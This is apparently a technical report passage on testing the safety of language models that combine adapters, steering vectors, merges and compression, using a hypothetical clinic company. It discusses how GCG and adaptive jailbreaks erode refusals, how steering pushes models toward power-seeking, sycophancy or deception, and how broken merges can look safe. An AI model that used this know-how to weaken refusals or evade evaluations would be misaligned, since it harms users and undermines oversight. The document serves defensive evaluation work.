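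Finally, the scoring was different. A classifier can identify the language of an answer and a program can count its words, but judging whether a text is "intensely emotional" takes a language model and is more open to disagreement. Kang and colleagues also limited answers to 64 tokens unless conciseness was one of the attributes, which gave the text less chance to become repetitive or incoherent.

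Adding vectors may have a further limit that better settings cannot remove. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built joint vectors directly from examples that showed two personality traits at once. They scaled each joint vector to length one and found the weighted sum of the two single-trait vectors that was closest to it. The remaining difference had an average length of 0.38 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.35 in Qwen3 8B and 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B.

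Even with a leftover of 0.38, the best sum had a cosine of about 0.92 with the joint vector, so addition captured most of it. The best weights were often unequal, such as 0.93 and 0.25 for one pair in Llama. Zai and colleagues did not test whether the best sum steers the model as well as the joint vector.

### Alternatives to plain addition

**Rotation.** Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, turns part of the activation toward the traits instead of simply adding vectors. It first finds the subspace that contains all the trait vectors, along with one extra direction for each trait, and splits the activation into the part inside this subspace and the rest:

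h = h(in) + h(rest)

For each trait, it then checks whether the activation points against the trait's vector. The target direction t is a weighted sum of the vectors the activation opposes, scaled to length one, with more weight on those it opposes most. If there are any, the activation becomes

h′ = ‖h(in)‖t + h(rest)

This keeps the activation at its original length, so ORBIT can act in every layer without the changes building up as they do with addition. An optional step then adds a small vector for each trait that still needs strengthening.

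Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama 3.2 3B toward pairs of traits such as humor, empathy and deception. The average trait score, out of 10, was 1.8 without steering, 2.5 with plain addition and 4.0 with ORBIT, and coherence was about the same with both methods. Much of ORBIT's benefit may come from the step it adds to rotation, which is itself a form of addition. In a test on Qwen2.5 7B, rotation alone raised the average score for pairs from about 2.1 to 2.4, and including the extra step raised it to 3.5.

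Rotation does not remove every conflict between traits. For the opposed traits "concise" and "expert", ORBIT raised the "concise" score only from 5.8 to 6.4 and the "expert" score only from 7.5 to 7.7. When three tones were combined, the worst-performing tone lost about a point on average, the same as with plain addition.

Ghasemi and colleagues did not test refusals. Keeping the activation's length fixed does not protect refusals, because if part of the refusal direction lies inside the trait subspace, the rotation overwrites whatever the prompt had put there. Each added trait can enlarge the subspace by two dimensions, which makes overlap with the refusal direction more likely.

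*SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) chooses a layer for each trait while the model generates text. At each token, the method measures how closely each layer's recent activations match each trait's vector, compared with their usual match and with the other traits. It then adds each vector at the layer where this relative match is strongest. While the model processes the prompt, the method instead adds the average of all the vectors at every layer.

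SYNC was compared with a single averaged vector and with separate layers fixed in advance for steering Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B toward three or four harmful traits at once, such as power-seeking and sycophancy. SYNC had the strongest effect in 21 of 28 comparisons, and in 15 of them its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant.

Most of SYNC's gain came from the step that acts on the prompt, rather than from choosing layers while the model generates its response. That step steers every layer, while the fixed method steers one layer per trait, so some of the gain may come from steering more layers.

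In the same results, adding each vector at its own fixed layer had a stronger effect than adding their average at a single layer in 17 of the 28 comparisons. That advantage is modest, given that averaging three or four vectors cuts each one to a third or a quarter of its strength.

SYNC would also be harder to test for safety. It can steer different layers from one token to the next, so a harmful prompt and a harmless one can lead to different interventions. The company would have to run its refusal tests with the controller switched on, because a test with fixed layers would cover a different configuration. Wicaksana and colleagues measured the traits but not refusals.

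**Trained steering tokens.** Radevski and colleagues train a new input token for each behavior, such as answering in French or using 50 to 70 words, instead of editing the activations. They also train an "and" token on pairs of behaviors so that it learns to combine them. The model's weights stay frozen.

The tests on Qwen3 8B used pairs of requirements that were absent from the "and" token's training. The answers met both requirements 76.9% of the time with steering tokens, 71.8% with written instructions, 44.8% with merged adapters and 0.5% with added steering vectors. The last figure is weak evidence of how vectors interact, because steering vectors are poor at meeting exact requirements such as word counts even when used alone. A judge also rated the quality of the steering-vector answers at 1.1 out of 5, so the text was mostly broken.

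With three behaviors, accuracy differed by more than 20 points on average between the best and worst token orders. Radevski and colleagues tested languages, lengths and formats but not refusals.

### Steering a model that carries an adapter or a merge

The clinic company plans to use its vectors on a model that already has adapters. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, the fixed numbers that a layer adds to its output. With an adapter loaded on the same layer, the output is

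(W + ΔW)h + b + αv

where b is the bias. The adapter's contribution, ΔWh, changes with the prompt, while the vector's contribution does not. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses this close relationship to turn fine-tuning updates into steering vectors, and reports that the resulting vectors can be added together accurately. A developer could in principle use the same approach to compare an adapter and a vector before combining them.

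What happens after that layer is harder to predict, because an adapter can change how later layers respond to the vector. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained an adapter that lets a model detect when someone has added a steering vector. The vector's effect on later activations was fairly predictable both with and without the adapter, but it pointed in a different direction in each case. The adapted model detected steering when the effect predicted for it was added to its activations, but not when the effect predicted for the original model was added. The study did not measure refusals. Its adapter was also trained specifically to react to steering, so an ordinary medical adapter might change the response less.

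There is some evidence about refusals in fine-tuned models. In the early tests on Llama 2, steering a fine-tuned model toward refusal unexpectedly lowered its refusal score. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, had better results with medical, legal and financial versions of safety-trained models. They take the refusal direction r from the original chat model and build it into the fine-tuned model's weights. They show that this edit is equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the activation:

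h′ = h + βr

In the final version of the method, β is larger when the activation resembles those that harmful prompts produce, so steering should have little effect on harmless prompts.

The results of a simpler version, without that restriction, depended on which model the refusal direction came from. On a medical version of Llama 2 7B Chat, the GCG attack succeeded 31% of the time before the edit. The rate fell to 4% with the refusal direction from the original chat model, but only to 25% with a direction computed from the medical model itself.

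The layer mattered just as much. The same vector reduced the rate to 4% at the layer where the researchers had found the medical model's own refusal direction, but only to 20% at the layer where they had found the original chat model's. A company that tuned a vector before fine-tuning its model and kept the same layer afterwards could lose much of the vector's benefit.

The medical model answered no plain requests harmfully before the edit and at most 1% after any of these three changes, so testing with plain requests alone would not have revealed any of this. With a different attack, which manipulates the model's word selection, the best edit raised the success rate slightly, from 1.4% to 2.8%.

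Chhabra and colleagues tested a vector built to strengthen refusals, on models with a single kind of fine-tuning. None of the studies described here measured refusals after adding a harmless vector, such as one for tone, to a model with adapters or merged weights.

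## Choosing which combinations to test

The clinic company has two adapters and one steering vector, so it can switch its parts on and off in eight ways and could test them all. A company with 20 adapters has 20 to test alone, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 1,048,575 possible combinations of one or more. If a safety test took ten minutes on one machine, testing every combination would take about 20 years. Allowing each adapter two strengths, such as half and full, raises the count to about 3.5 billion, and varying the order of the steps would raise it further.

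Most of these combinations will never run, so the company should start by finding out which ones can.

### Listing the configurations that can run

An inventory should record everything that changes how the model computes its answers: the exact version of the base model, the adapters and vectors, their strengths, the merging method and the order of the steps. It should also record numerical precision, because companies often save memory by storing weights with fewer bits, which changes the weights.

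Some configurations occur by accident. If the server fails to load a safety adapter, the model may keep answering without it. If customers can switch features on and off, the inventory should include every setting they can reach, even ones the company didn't plan.

The easiest way to shorten the inventory is to limit how many adapters can run at once. With 20 adapters and a limit of two, there are 211 configurations, counting the one with no adapter. Testing them takes about 35 hours at ten minutes each. With a limit of three, there are 1,351 configurations. An approved list is stricter. The server loads only the combinations on it, so the number of tests equals its length. Either approach works only if the software enforces it and the adapter strengths are fixed, because letting users set strengths freely makes the number of configurations practically unlimited.

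Automatic routers, which choose the adapters to load for each prompt, make the inventory much harder to write. The router in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2026) compares the prompt with examples of known tasks, such as translation, and has already paired each task with its best adapter. It picks the K most similar tasks and averages their adapters' updates, giving more weight to tasks that more closely resemble the prompt.

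Dhasade and colleagues tested the router with 48 adapters and with a public pool of more than 1,500. A router that picks three adapters from 48 can produce 17,296 different sets, and the weights also change from prompt to prompt, so no list can include every exact configuration. Each task is paired with one adapter in advance, so a router with 48 tasks can load at most 48 adapters, however large the pool is.

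A company with a router could make the list finite by limiting K and rounding the weights to a few fixed values. It should also send its harmful test prompts through the router and record which adapters are loaded, because only the configuration that the router builds for a request will answer it. Rewording a request can change that configuration. For example, the router might load the medical adapter for a plain question about a dangerous dose, but a creative-writing adapter for the same question in a story. The refusal test therefore needs several wordings of each request.

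### Checking the parts first

Testing a combination is a waste of time if one of its parts is broken. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) proposes two quick checks for public adapters. The base model named in the adapter's configuration file must match the company's model exactly, and the adapter's update must be large enough to have an effect. The paper measures the update's size as the square root of the sum of its squared values, and requires more than 1.0.

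Two adapters listed for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed. One was meant to specialize in code, but its update had a size of 0.02 and left the model practically unchanged. The other's update had a size of 46, and its configuration file listed the base model as Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

To measure the effect of the faulty adapters, Aharon and colleagues first took four adapters that had passed both checks, added them to Llama 3.1 at full strength, and tested the model on 1,319 school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 9.2 percentage points lower than without the adapters. When they replaced two of the four with the faulty ones, it was 21.7 points lower. The faulty adapters therefore made merging look about 12 points more harmful than it was, though the paper's summary gives a rougher figure of about 10 points.

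Almost all of the extra damage came from the adapter made for a different base model. Aharon and colleagues attribute the damage to this mismatch, but the adapter's update was also nearly three times as large as the largest update among the four sound adapters. They did not test the adapter on Llama 3, its correct base, so it may damage any model.

A quick look at the model's answers would not have revealed that one adapter was made for a different base model. On ten short prompts, that adapter changed the model's next-word predictions less than the mathematics adapter did, even though the mathematics adapter matched the base model. Reading one line of the configuration file took less work and was more reliable.

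Aharon and colleagues also searched a public website for adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 and randomly chose 80 from the results. Only six passed both checks. Many of the other 74 would work well on the model they were made for. For example, nearly all the Mistral adapters that could be loaded were for version 0.1 or 0.2. The failure rate therefore measures how often someone who trusted the search results would get an adapter unsuited to the intended model.

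These experiments measured mathematics and code, not refusals. For safety, an adapter with no effect could be as serious a problem as one with the wrong base. If the clinic company's safety adapter had an update of size 0.02, it would cause no false refusals or loss of medical accuracy, but it would also provide no protection. The company would discover this only by checking whether the adapter increases refusals of harmful requests.

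Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that an adapter can pass both checks and still be harmful. People can also deliberately make components that pass every test alone but fail when combined, so checks on single components can't guarantee that a combination is safe.

### Testing a pair with four cells

To find out what combining two parts adds, a company needs to test the same model four times: with neither part, with each part alone and with both. It can use the test with both parts to decide whether the combination is safe enough to release, and the other three to help work out what to change if it isn't.

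Testing the base model without A or B shows which weaknesses it already has. In SkillSafe-Bench, Ma and colleagues found that the GCG attack succeeded more often against unmodified Qwen than against its mathematics merges, so a company that tested only the merges might have removed the mathematics adapter without making the model safer. If A fails alone, the company can repair or replace it. If A and B each pass alone but fail together, the company can lower their strengths or prevent them from being loaded together.

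Calculating the interaction, the part of the combined effect that the separate effects don't explain, also requires all four results. Aharon and colleagues' results include two complete sets of four, but for mathematics accuracy rather than safety. In the Llama row, "neither" means the model with its four sound adapters, before the researchers added the faulty ones.

| Model, part A and part B | Neither | A | B | Both | Interaction |
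|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, mathematics adapter and general-language adapter | 49.8% | 52.7% | 36.5% | 44.7% | +5.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no-effect adapter and wrong-base adapter | 61.5% | 61.2% | 38.1% | 36.7% | −1.1 points |

The four cells suggest that the two Mistral adapters complement each other, even though merging them lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. The general-language adapter alone lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, and adding the mathematics adapter recovered more of that loss than its own small benefit would predict. In the Llama row, the interaction is close to zero, as expected when one part has no effect.

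The four sound Llama adapters give a similar result. Used alone, they changed accuracy by −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points, which sums to −10.6. Adding all four at full strength lowered accuracy by 10.5 points in the paper's main run and by 9.2 in a later run. The paper describes this loss as interference, but the adapters' separate effects are enough to explain it. That sum has an error of several points, so there could still be a small interaction.

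Each part should have the same strength in every cell where it appears. If the combined model averages the two adapters, the A-alone cell should contain A at half strength, because otherwise the comparison changes A's strength as well as adding B. The testing software should also stay the same. When Aharon and colleagues reran one of their merges with a newer version, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 61.5%. An interaction is calculated from four measurements, so its standard error is about twice that of a single cell if the errors are independent. For the Mistral pair, the standard error is about 2.8 points, so the 5.3-point interaction is suggestive but not certain. Using the same prompts in all four cells usually reduces this error.

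Each pair needs four cells, but pairs share most of them. For 20 adapters, one test with no adapter, 20 tests of single adapters and 190 tests of pairs provide all four cells for every pair. These 211 configurations are also all the ones that a limit of two adapters allows. SkillSafe-Bench ran 400 plain requests on each of 120 merged models, so a static test of this size is realistic. An adaptive test of every pair would take much more work.

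### Covering arrays

Software testers use covering arrays to cover every pair with far fewer tests. A covering array is a list of configurations in which, for any two switches, every combination of settings appears at least once. NIST, the US standards institute, gives an example with four switches and five configurations, shown here with four invented adapters as the switches.

| Configuration | Medical | Formatting | Translation | Summary |
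|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | on |
| 4 | on | on | off | on |
| 5 | on | on | on | off |

For any two columns, the rows include both off, both on, and each on without the other. Testing every combination of four on/off switches would take 16 configurations.

The saving grows quickly with the number of adapters. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum for pairs. It is the smallest n for which

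C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

where k is the number of switches, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. Seven configurations are enough for only 15 adapters, but eight are enough for 35, so a company with 20 adapters needs eight. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) confirms that the minimum for on/off pairs is known for any number of switches.

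Eight configurations are enough to test every on/off combination of each pair of adapters, for up to 35 adapters. In the first configuration, all the adapters are off. Each adapter is then on in four of the other seven, and no two adapters have the same four. The limit is 35 because there are 35 ways to choose four configurations from seven. Any two choices of four from seven overlap, so every pair is on together at least once. The two choices also differ, so each adapter is on at least once without the other.

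Eight tests would take 80 minutes instead of 35 hours. But those seven configurations have an average of more than 11 of the 20 adapters on at once, which can hide a dangerous pair in several ways.

Another adapter may cancel a fault that two adapters cause together. In the earlier threshold example, parts A and B together lowered the average safety margin from 3 to −0.4, and the model failed on 65.5% of harmful prompts. Suppose these are the medical and formatting adapters in the table, and that the translation and summary adapters each raise the margin by 2. The medical and formatting adapters are on together only in configurations 4 and 5, each time with one of the other two, so the failure rate would be 5.5% in both. No configuration in the table has exactly two adapters on, so these tests would miss the 65.5% failure rate.

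The model may also stop working properly. When Aharon and colleagues added their four sound adapters one at a time, mathematics accuracy fell at every step, from 70.7% to 68.5%, 65.1%, 62.9% and 61.5%. With 11 adapters at full strength, a model might produce gibberish, which would count as harmless in a safety test. If the company averages its adapters instead of stacking them, each has a weight of one-eleventh, which could make the effect of a dangerous pair too weak to detect.

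A failed test is hard to interpret too. Any of the 55 pairs among the eleven adapters could have caused the failure. It could also have come from 11 small reductions in the safety margin adding up, rather than from any one pair, in a configuration that no customer would ever use.

The case for covering arrays rests on experience with ordinary software. In its FAQ, NIST reports that one or two factors cause most software failures and that it has seen no failure involving more than six. It still warns that testing pairs is not enough, because many failures need three or more conditions. Nobody has shown that refusals follow the same pattern, and they may not. A software bug typically appears when a few specific conditions are all true, but every part of a combination can shrink the safety margin a little, so a safety failure may depend on the combined effect of all the parts.

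Testing all 190 pairs is clearly better for a company that never loads more than two adapters at once. Each test then covers a configuration that customers can actually use, and a failure shows which pair is at fault. If the limit is three, the company could cover the pairs by testing triples instead. Each triple contains three pairs, so this takes at least 64 tests. However, the third adapter in a triple could still hide a fault that the other two cause together.

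Covering arrays are more useful for settings that always have some value, such as high or low strength, full or reduced precision, and one of two merging methods. Every row of the array is then a realistic configuration, because no row loads an unusual number of parts. The arrays can also cover larger groups of settings. For 12 on/off settings, Lawrence and colleagues list 15 as the minimum number of configurations needed to cover every combination of values for any three settings.

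### When order matters

A developer can stack adapters, or add several steering vectors at one layer, in any order and get the same sum. Order matters when a step depends on the result of the one before. For example, averaging adapters A and B and then averaging the result with C gives A, B and C weights of ¼, ¼ and ½, while starting with B and C gives ½, ¼ and ¼. Compressing a model before merging in an adapter can also produce different parameters from compressing it afterwards.

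In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) studied how the order of changes to a model affects the result. They tested 417 combinations, mostly on Llama 3 8B, using three kinds of change: editing, which replaces a fact the model has learned; unlearning, which tries to remove hazardous knowledge; and compression, which either sets some weights to zero (pruning) or stores weights with fewer bits (quantization). They applied each pair in both orders.

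They then calculated two measures from the scores s₁ and s₂ in the two orders, where 1 is a perfect score:

order sensitivity = |s₁ − s₂|

order-free error = 1 − max(s₁, s₂)

Order sensitivity shows how much a company could lose by choosing the wrong order, and order-free error shows how much it loses even with the better one. (The paper's formula for the second measure has the minimum, but its description and results use the maximum.)

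The editing method MEMIT succeeded on 95% of its edits when applied after light pruning but only 70% when applied before it, an order sensitivity of about 0.24. General knowledge scores were almost identical in the two orders, at 59.2% and 58.9%, so a company that measured only general ability would have missed the difference.

That 70% may be partly a fluke. It comes from setting 25% of the weights to zero, yet 85% of the edits survived when the researchers set 35% to zero. The order of editing and compressing made almost no difference on Mistral 7B Instruct or Yi 1.5 9B Chat. Editing first worked better with one kind of quantization, and compressing first worked better with another.

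The choice of unlearning method mattered just as much. Across three editing methods, the order sensitivity for edit success was at most 0.01 when the unlearning method was RMU and between 0.40 and 0.67 when it was gradient difference.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues also applied one pruning, one editing and one unlearning method in all six possible orders. The table shows their results for the chat version of Llama 3 8B. The hazardous-knowledge score should be low, and random guessing would give 25%.

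| Order | Edit success | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prune, edit, unlearn | 99.1% | 34.7% | 59.1% |
| Edit, prune, unlearn | 94.6% | 27.0% | 54.3% |
| Edit, unlearn, prune | 91.5% | 27.4% | 54.6% |
| Prune, unlearn, edit | 86.7% | 31.5% | 57.6% |
| Unlearn, prune, edit | 86.0% | 26.4% | 53.8% |
| Unlearn, edit, prune | 74.8% | 26.3% | 54.5% |

No order was best for everything. The order that ranked first on edits ranked last on removing hazardous knowledge, and vice versa. Editing, then pruning, then unlearning did better on both than the order Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest, which is compressing, then unlearning, then editing. This was true in this model and in the version without chat training, though general knowledge was 2 to 3 points lower.

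In *Prune-then-Quantize or Quantize-then-Prune?*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose a general rule that the weaker change should come first and the stronger one last. The stronger change is the one that lowers performance more when used alone. The advantage of this order should increase with the difference in strength. Their experiments on language and vision models support the rule for compression. Their proof assumes that an error in one layer does not affect the error in another, which is doubtful for stacked adapters because of the cross terms between layers.

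Neither study measured refusals, so a company can't use these results to choose a safe order. But they show that the inventory should include the order of the steps, and that a test in one order doesn't cover the other. If the clinic company compresses its chat model and then merges in its adapters, it should test the model built that way. If it might also compress after merging, it should add a fifth cell to the four-cell test for the model built in that order.

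### Deciding what to test first

Even a short inventory may contain more configurations than a company can test thoroughly. The company should run its full tests, including an adaptive attack, on every configuration that is common or could do serious harm. For the clinic company, this means the model that doctors use every day and any configuration that answers questions about drug doses, even if it is rarely used, because its mistakes could kill someone.

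The company can sample from the rest. If it picks 59 configurations at random and all of them pass, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the group would fail the same test. But 5% of 1,140 triples is 57, so dozens could still fail, and the company wouldn't know which ones. If usage records exist, sampling configurations in proportion to their use gives a better estimate of how often users would meet a failing one.

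Screens that need no prompts can help a company decide which combinations to test early. It could add up the task vectors in each configuration and measure how much of the sum lies in the safety subspace, or add up the steering vectors and measure the sum's overlap with the refusal direction. It should also use its existing test results for single parts. In the threshold model, two adapters that each raise the attack success rate slightly are more worrying together than two that leave it unchanged, so that pair should be tested early.

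The company should still test configurations that score well on a screen, because changes outside the safety subspace can also weaken refusals. It can check its ranking by including some low-ranked configurations in every round of tests. If these fail about as often as the high-ranked ones, the ranking is no better than random sampling.

The same inventory shows what to retest after a change. With 20 adapters and a limit of two, replacing one adapter affects 20 of the 211 configurations: the new adapter alone and its pairings with the other 19. Replacing the base model affects all 211.

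## What to measure before releasing a combination

Once the clinic company has chosen which configurations to test, it needs several measures for each one, because each measure in the table detects a failure that the others can miss.

| Measure | What the company tests | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack success rate | Fixed harmful requests, both plain and in known jailbreak templates | The model answers dangerous requests that anyone could type |
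| Adaptive attack success rate | Attacks that revise each request in response to the model | Refusals hold for a fixed list but not against a persistent user |
| False refusal rate | Harmless questions, including some that mention overdoses or poisons | The model refuses doctors' legitimate questions |
| Harm recognition | Medical questions for the model to grade by risk | The model still refuses but can no longer judge risk |
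| Narrow misalignment | Ordinary questions from each adapter's own field | The model gives harmful advice in response to harmless questions |
| Broad misalignment | Questions from other fields, with a separate score for each behavior | Deception or discrimination has spread beyond the training subject |
| Capability and coherence | Medical accuracy, report format, general skills and readable text | The model is broken, or one of its parts has no effect |

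The company needs both misalignment measures because, as Zhou and Rodolà found, harmful advice in an adapter's own field can outlast the broad misalignment.

The adaptive attack should target the exact configuration that will run, as it did in the tests by Xiong and colleagues. Reusing prompts that worked on the unmodified model would be quicker but could miss weaknesses that only the combination has. In SkillSafe-Bench, models that looked equally safe on plain requests differed widely under attack, so the company should run this test even if the static results are good.

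Running a GCG attack is practical for a configuration close to release. Ma and colleagues report that theirs took about 3.5 minutes per request, or three hours for 50 requests. At that speed, 400 requests would take about a day.

### Why a broken merge can look safe

Gibberish counts as harmless in an attack success rate, so a broken merge can score better than a working one. In a hypothetical example, a merge responds to 60% of harmful requests with gibberish, and 20% of its coherent answers are harmful. Its attack success rate is 8%. A model that always answers coherently and has a rate of 15% would look worse, even though its coherent answers are harmful less often.

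The company should therefore report the share of incoherent answers, and calculate the attack success rate for all answers and for coherent ones only. The answers that stay coherent may not be typical, which would skew the second rate. In the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B that Domingues and colleagues tested, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points, leaving fewer answers to score.

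Lost ability can also make a model look more misaligned than it is, because a model that has forgotten a fact may give a wrong answer that a judge counts as deceptive. Domingues and colleagues flag a result as doubtful if misalignment rose while the average score on three ability tests fell by more than 5 points. They didn't test merged models, but the same check works for them.

Each part should also still work in the combination. If the formatting adapter has stopped producing valid reports, someone will probably raise its mixing weight, and the safety results will then be for a model the company no longer uses.

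### Making a fair comparison

The company needs results for the unmodified base model, for each part alone and for the full combination. With two adapters, A and B, and a steering vector V, that makes five configurations, and the interaction is

F(A,B,V) − F(A) − F(B) − F(V) + 2F(none)

where F is the failure rate. If the full combination fails, testing the three pairs can show which parts to separate.

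The company should test all these configurations on the same prompts, using the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions), decoding settings (which control how the model picks each token) and numerical precision that doctors will use. Ma and colleagues always took the most likely token, but many deployed assistants choose partly at random, so a user can repeat a request and get a different answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. If the assistant chooses tokens partly at random, the company should sample several answers per prompt.

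Some models can reason in writing before they answer, and turning this reasoning on or off can matter more than any other setting. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on 6,000 medical answers, three-quarters of them subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions. With reasoning off, the same weights gave harmful answers to 42%. This was a single change to a safety-trained model, but a company that tested a combination with reasoning on and later switched it off to save money could see a similar unexpected rise in harmful answers.

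Kaplan's scores for one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, so the company should run every configuration on the same server and test at least one of them twice. The difference between the two runs shows how much scores vary when nothing has changed.

The company should also test strengths on either side of the planned value. In the invented threshold example, parts A and B at half strength had a failure rate of 9.7%. The rate would be 5.1% at a strength of 0.4 and 16.9% at 0.6. A small mistake in the adapters' scaling constants could therefore raise the failure rate by almost three-quarters, and a single test at the planned strength would not reveal this. Lower strengths need testing too, because weakening a safety adapter can raise the failure rate.

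### How many prompts are enough

Suppose a configuration gives no harmful answers to n independent prompts. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is roughly 3/n. With 400 prompts the bound is 0.75%, so a perfect score is still compatible with one failure in every 130 or so requests. The bound also applies only to requests like the ones in the test.

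Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring one rate. At a failure rate near 10%, the standard error of a rate from 400 prompts is √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of an interaction between two parts, which is calculated from four such rates, is twice that, or 3 points, if the rates come from independent groups of prompts. Kaplan defines the smallest detectable change as 2.8 standard errors, a change large enough for a test at the usual 5% level to detect 80% of the time.

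| Prompts per configuration | Upper bound after no failures | Standard error of one rate near 10% | Standard error of the interaction | Smallest detectable interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 4.2 points | 8.5 points | 24 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0 points | 6.0 points | 17 points |
| 400 | 0.75% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points | 8.4 points |
| 1,600 | 0.19% | 0.75 points | 1.5 points | 4.2 points |

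Fifty prompts are therefore far too few to detect small changes. When 28% of 50 attacks succeeded against one of Ma and colleagues' merges, the 95% interval ran from 17% to 42%. Kaplan's test of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the models compared.

Using the same prompts in every configuration can help, because some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard whatever the company adds. For each prompt, the company sets y to 1 if the answer was harmful and 0 if it wasn't, then calculates

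d = y(A,B) − y(A) − y(B) + y(none)

The average of d is the interaction, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. If the results have a correlation of ρ between every two configurations, the standard error is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce an error of 3 points to 2.1, the same gain as doubling the number of prompts. Uneven correlations can help less or increase the error, so the company should calculate the standard error from its own values of d. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for comparing two models on the same prompts and for choosing the sample size in advance.

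Testing the same requests under both conditions can make even a small test useful when a change is large and goes one way. In one of Ma and colleagues' mathematics merges, eight of 50 requests failed when asked plainly but succeeded under the GCG attack, and none did the reverse. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur 0.8% of the time.

The prompts also have to be independent. Kaplan used six versions of each of 30 questions but based the error estimates on the 30 questions, not the 180 prompts, because a model that fails one wording is likely to fail the others. Similarly, putting 67 requests into six jailbreak templates gives about 400 prompts but much less information than 400 separate requests.

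Testing more configurations raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. If ten configurations all have a true failure rate exactly at the company's limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The company should therefore retest the configuration it picks on new prompts. More comparisons also produce more false alarms, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for the number of comparisons.

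### Checking the judges

These calculations assume that every label is right, but the labels usually come from another language model. If the judge flags a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, a true failure rate R appears as

sR + f(1 − R)

Kaplan's judge flagged 77% of a set of subtly harmful medical answers and none of the correct ones. If 10% of a model's answers were harmful in this way, that judge would flag 7.7%. If it flagged none of 400 answers, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 1%, rather than the 0.75% for a judge that misses nothing.

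The same errors shrink the measured interaction. The f terms cancel, leaving (s − f) times the true interaction. This holds only if the judge makes the same errors in every configuration, which is doubtful here because the formatting adapter and the tone vector both change how answers look. A judge that detects harmful advice in plain paragraphs might miss it in a tidy clinical report.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both error rates from a small set of human labels, then adjusts the passing score for those errors and for the uncertainty in the estimates. The company could do this too, but its human labels should come from every configuration it compares.

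Published evaluations, which measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, show that the judges are imperfect. Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely.

| Study | Judge | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | HarmBench classifier | 0.78 |
| Ma and colleagues | Llama Guard 3 | 0.42 |
| Ma and colleagues | Harmful only if both flag it | 0.66 |
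| Domingues and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.74 |
| Domingues and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 |
| Domingues and colleagues | Misaligned only if both flag it | 0.71 |

In both studies, counting an answer as harmful only when two judges agreed matched the human labels less well than using the better judge alone. This rule reduces false alarms but misses any harmful answer that either judge misses, and missing harmful answers is the worse mistake in a release test. A second judge is more useful for finding answers that people should read.

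Two judges can also make the same mistakes. In Domingues and colleagues' study, the judges agreed with each other (kappa 0.80) more than either agreed with the human labels, though the comparison is loose because the human-labeled set deliberately included many hard cases. On answers about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, each judge's kappa with the human labels was only 0.30, but that estimate comes from very few answers.

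People should read every answer that either judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. That sample has to be large if the limit is strict. If reviewers read 100 unflagged answers and find nothing harmful, up to 3% of the unflagged answers could still be harmful. For a final release test with a limit of 1% or 2%, reading all 400 answers makes more sense, and takes less than seven hours at a minute each.

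### From first test to decision

The clinic company can now test its full configuration, with the medical adapter, the formatting adapter and the warm-tone vector. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company uses 400 separate prompts for each measure and sets its limits before it sees any results. A configuration passes only if the upper 95% bound on the rate, not just the measured rate, is below the limit.

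Each part passes every measure when tested alone. The full configuration gives these results.

| Measure | Limit | Result | 95% bound | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack success rate | 2% | 0.5% | 1.6% | Pass |
| Adaptive attack success rate | 15% | 23% | 27% | Fail |
| False refusal rate | 6% | 3% | 5% | Pass |
| Dangerous questions graded as harmless | 3% | 1% | 2.3% | Pass |
| Harmful answers to ordinary medical questions | 1% | 0% | 0.75% | Pass |
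| Largest rise in any broad misaligned behavior | 5 points | 1 point | 3 points | Pass |
| Loss of medical accuracy | 5 points | 1 point | 4 points | Pass |

The company now looks at the adaptive results for each part.

| Configuration | Adaptive attack success rate | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified base model | 6% | 8% |
| Medical adapter | 9% | 12% |
| Formatting adapter | 7% | 9% |
| Warm-tone vector | 10% | 13% |
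| All three parts | 23% | 27% |

The separate effects predict a rate of 6 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 14%, so the interaction is 9 points. With independent groups of prompts, the interaction's standard error would be about 4 points. The company used the same prompts throughout and found a standard error of 3 points, which puts the interaction between about 3 and 15 points.

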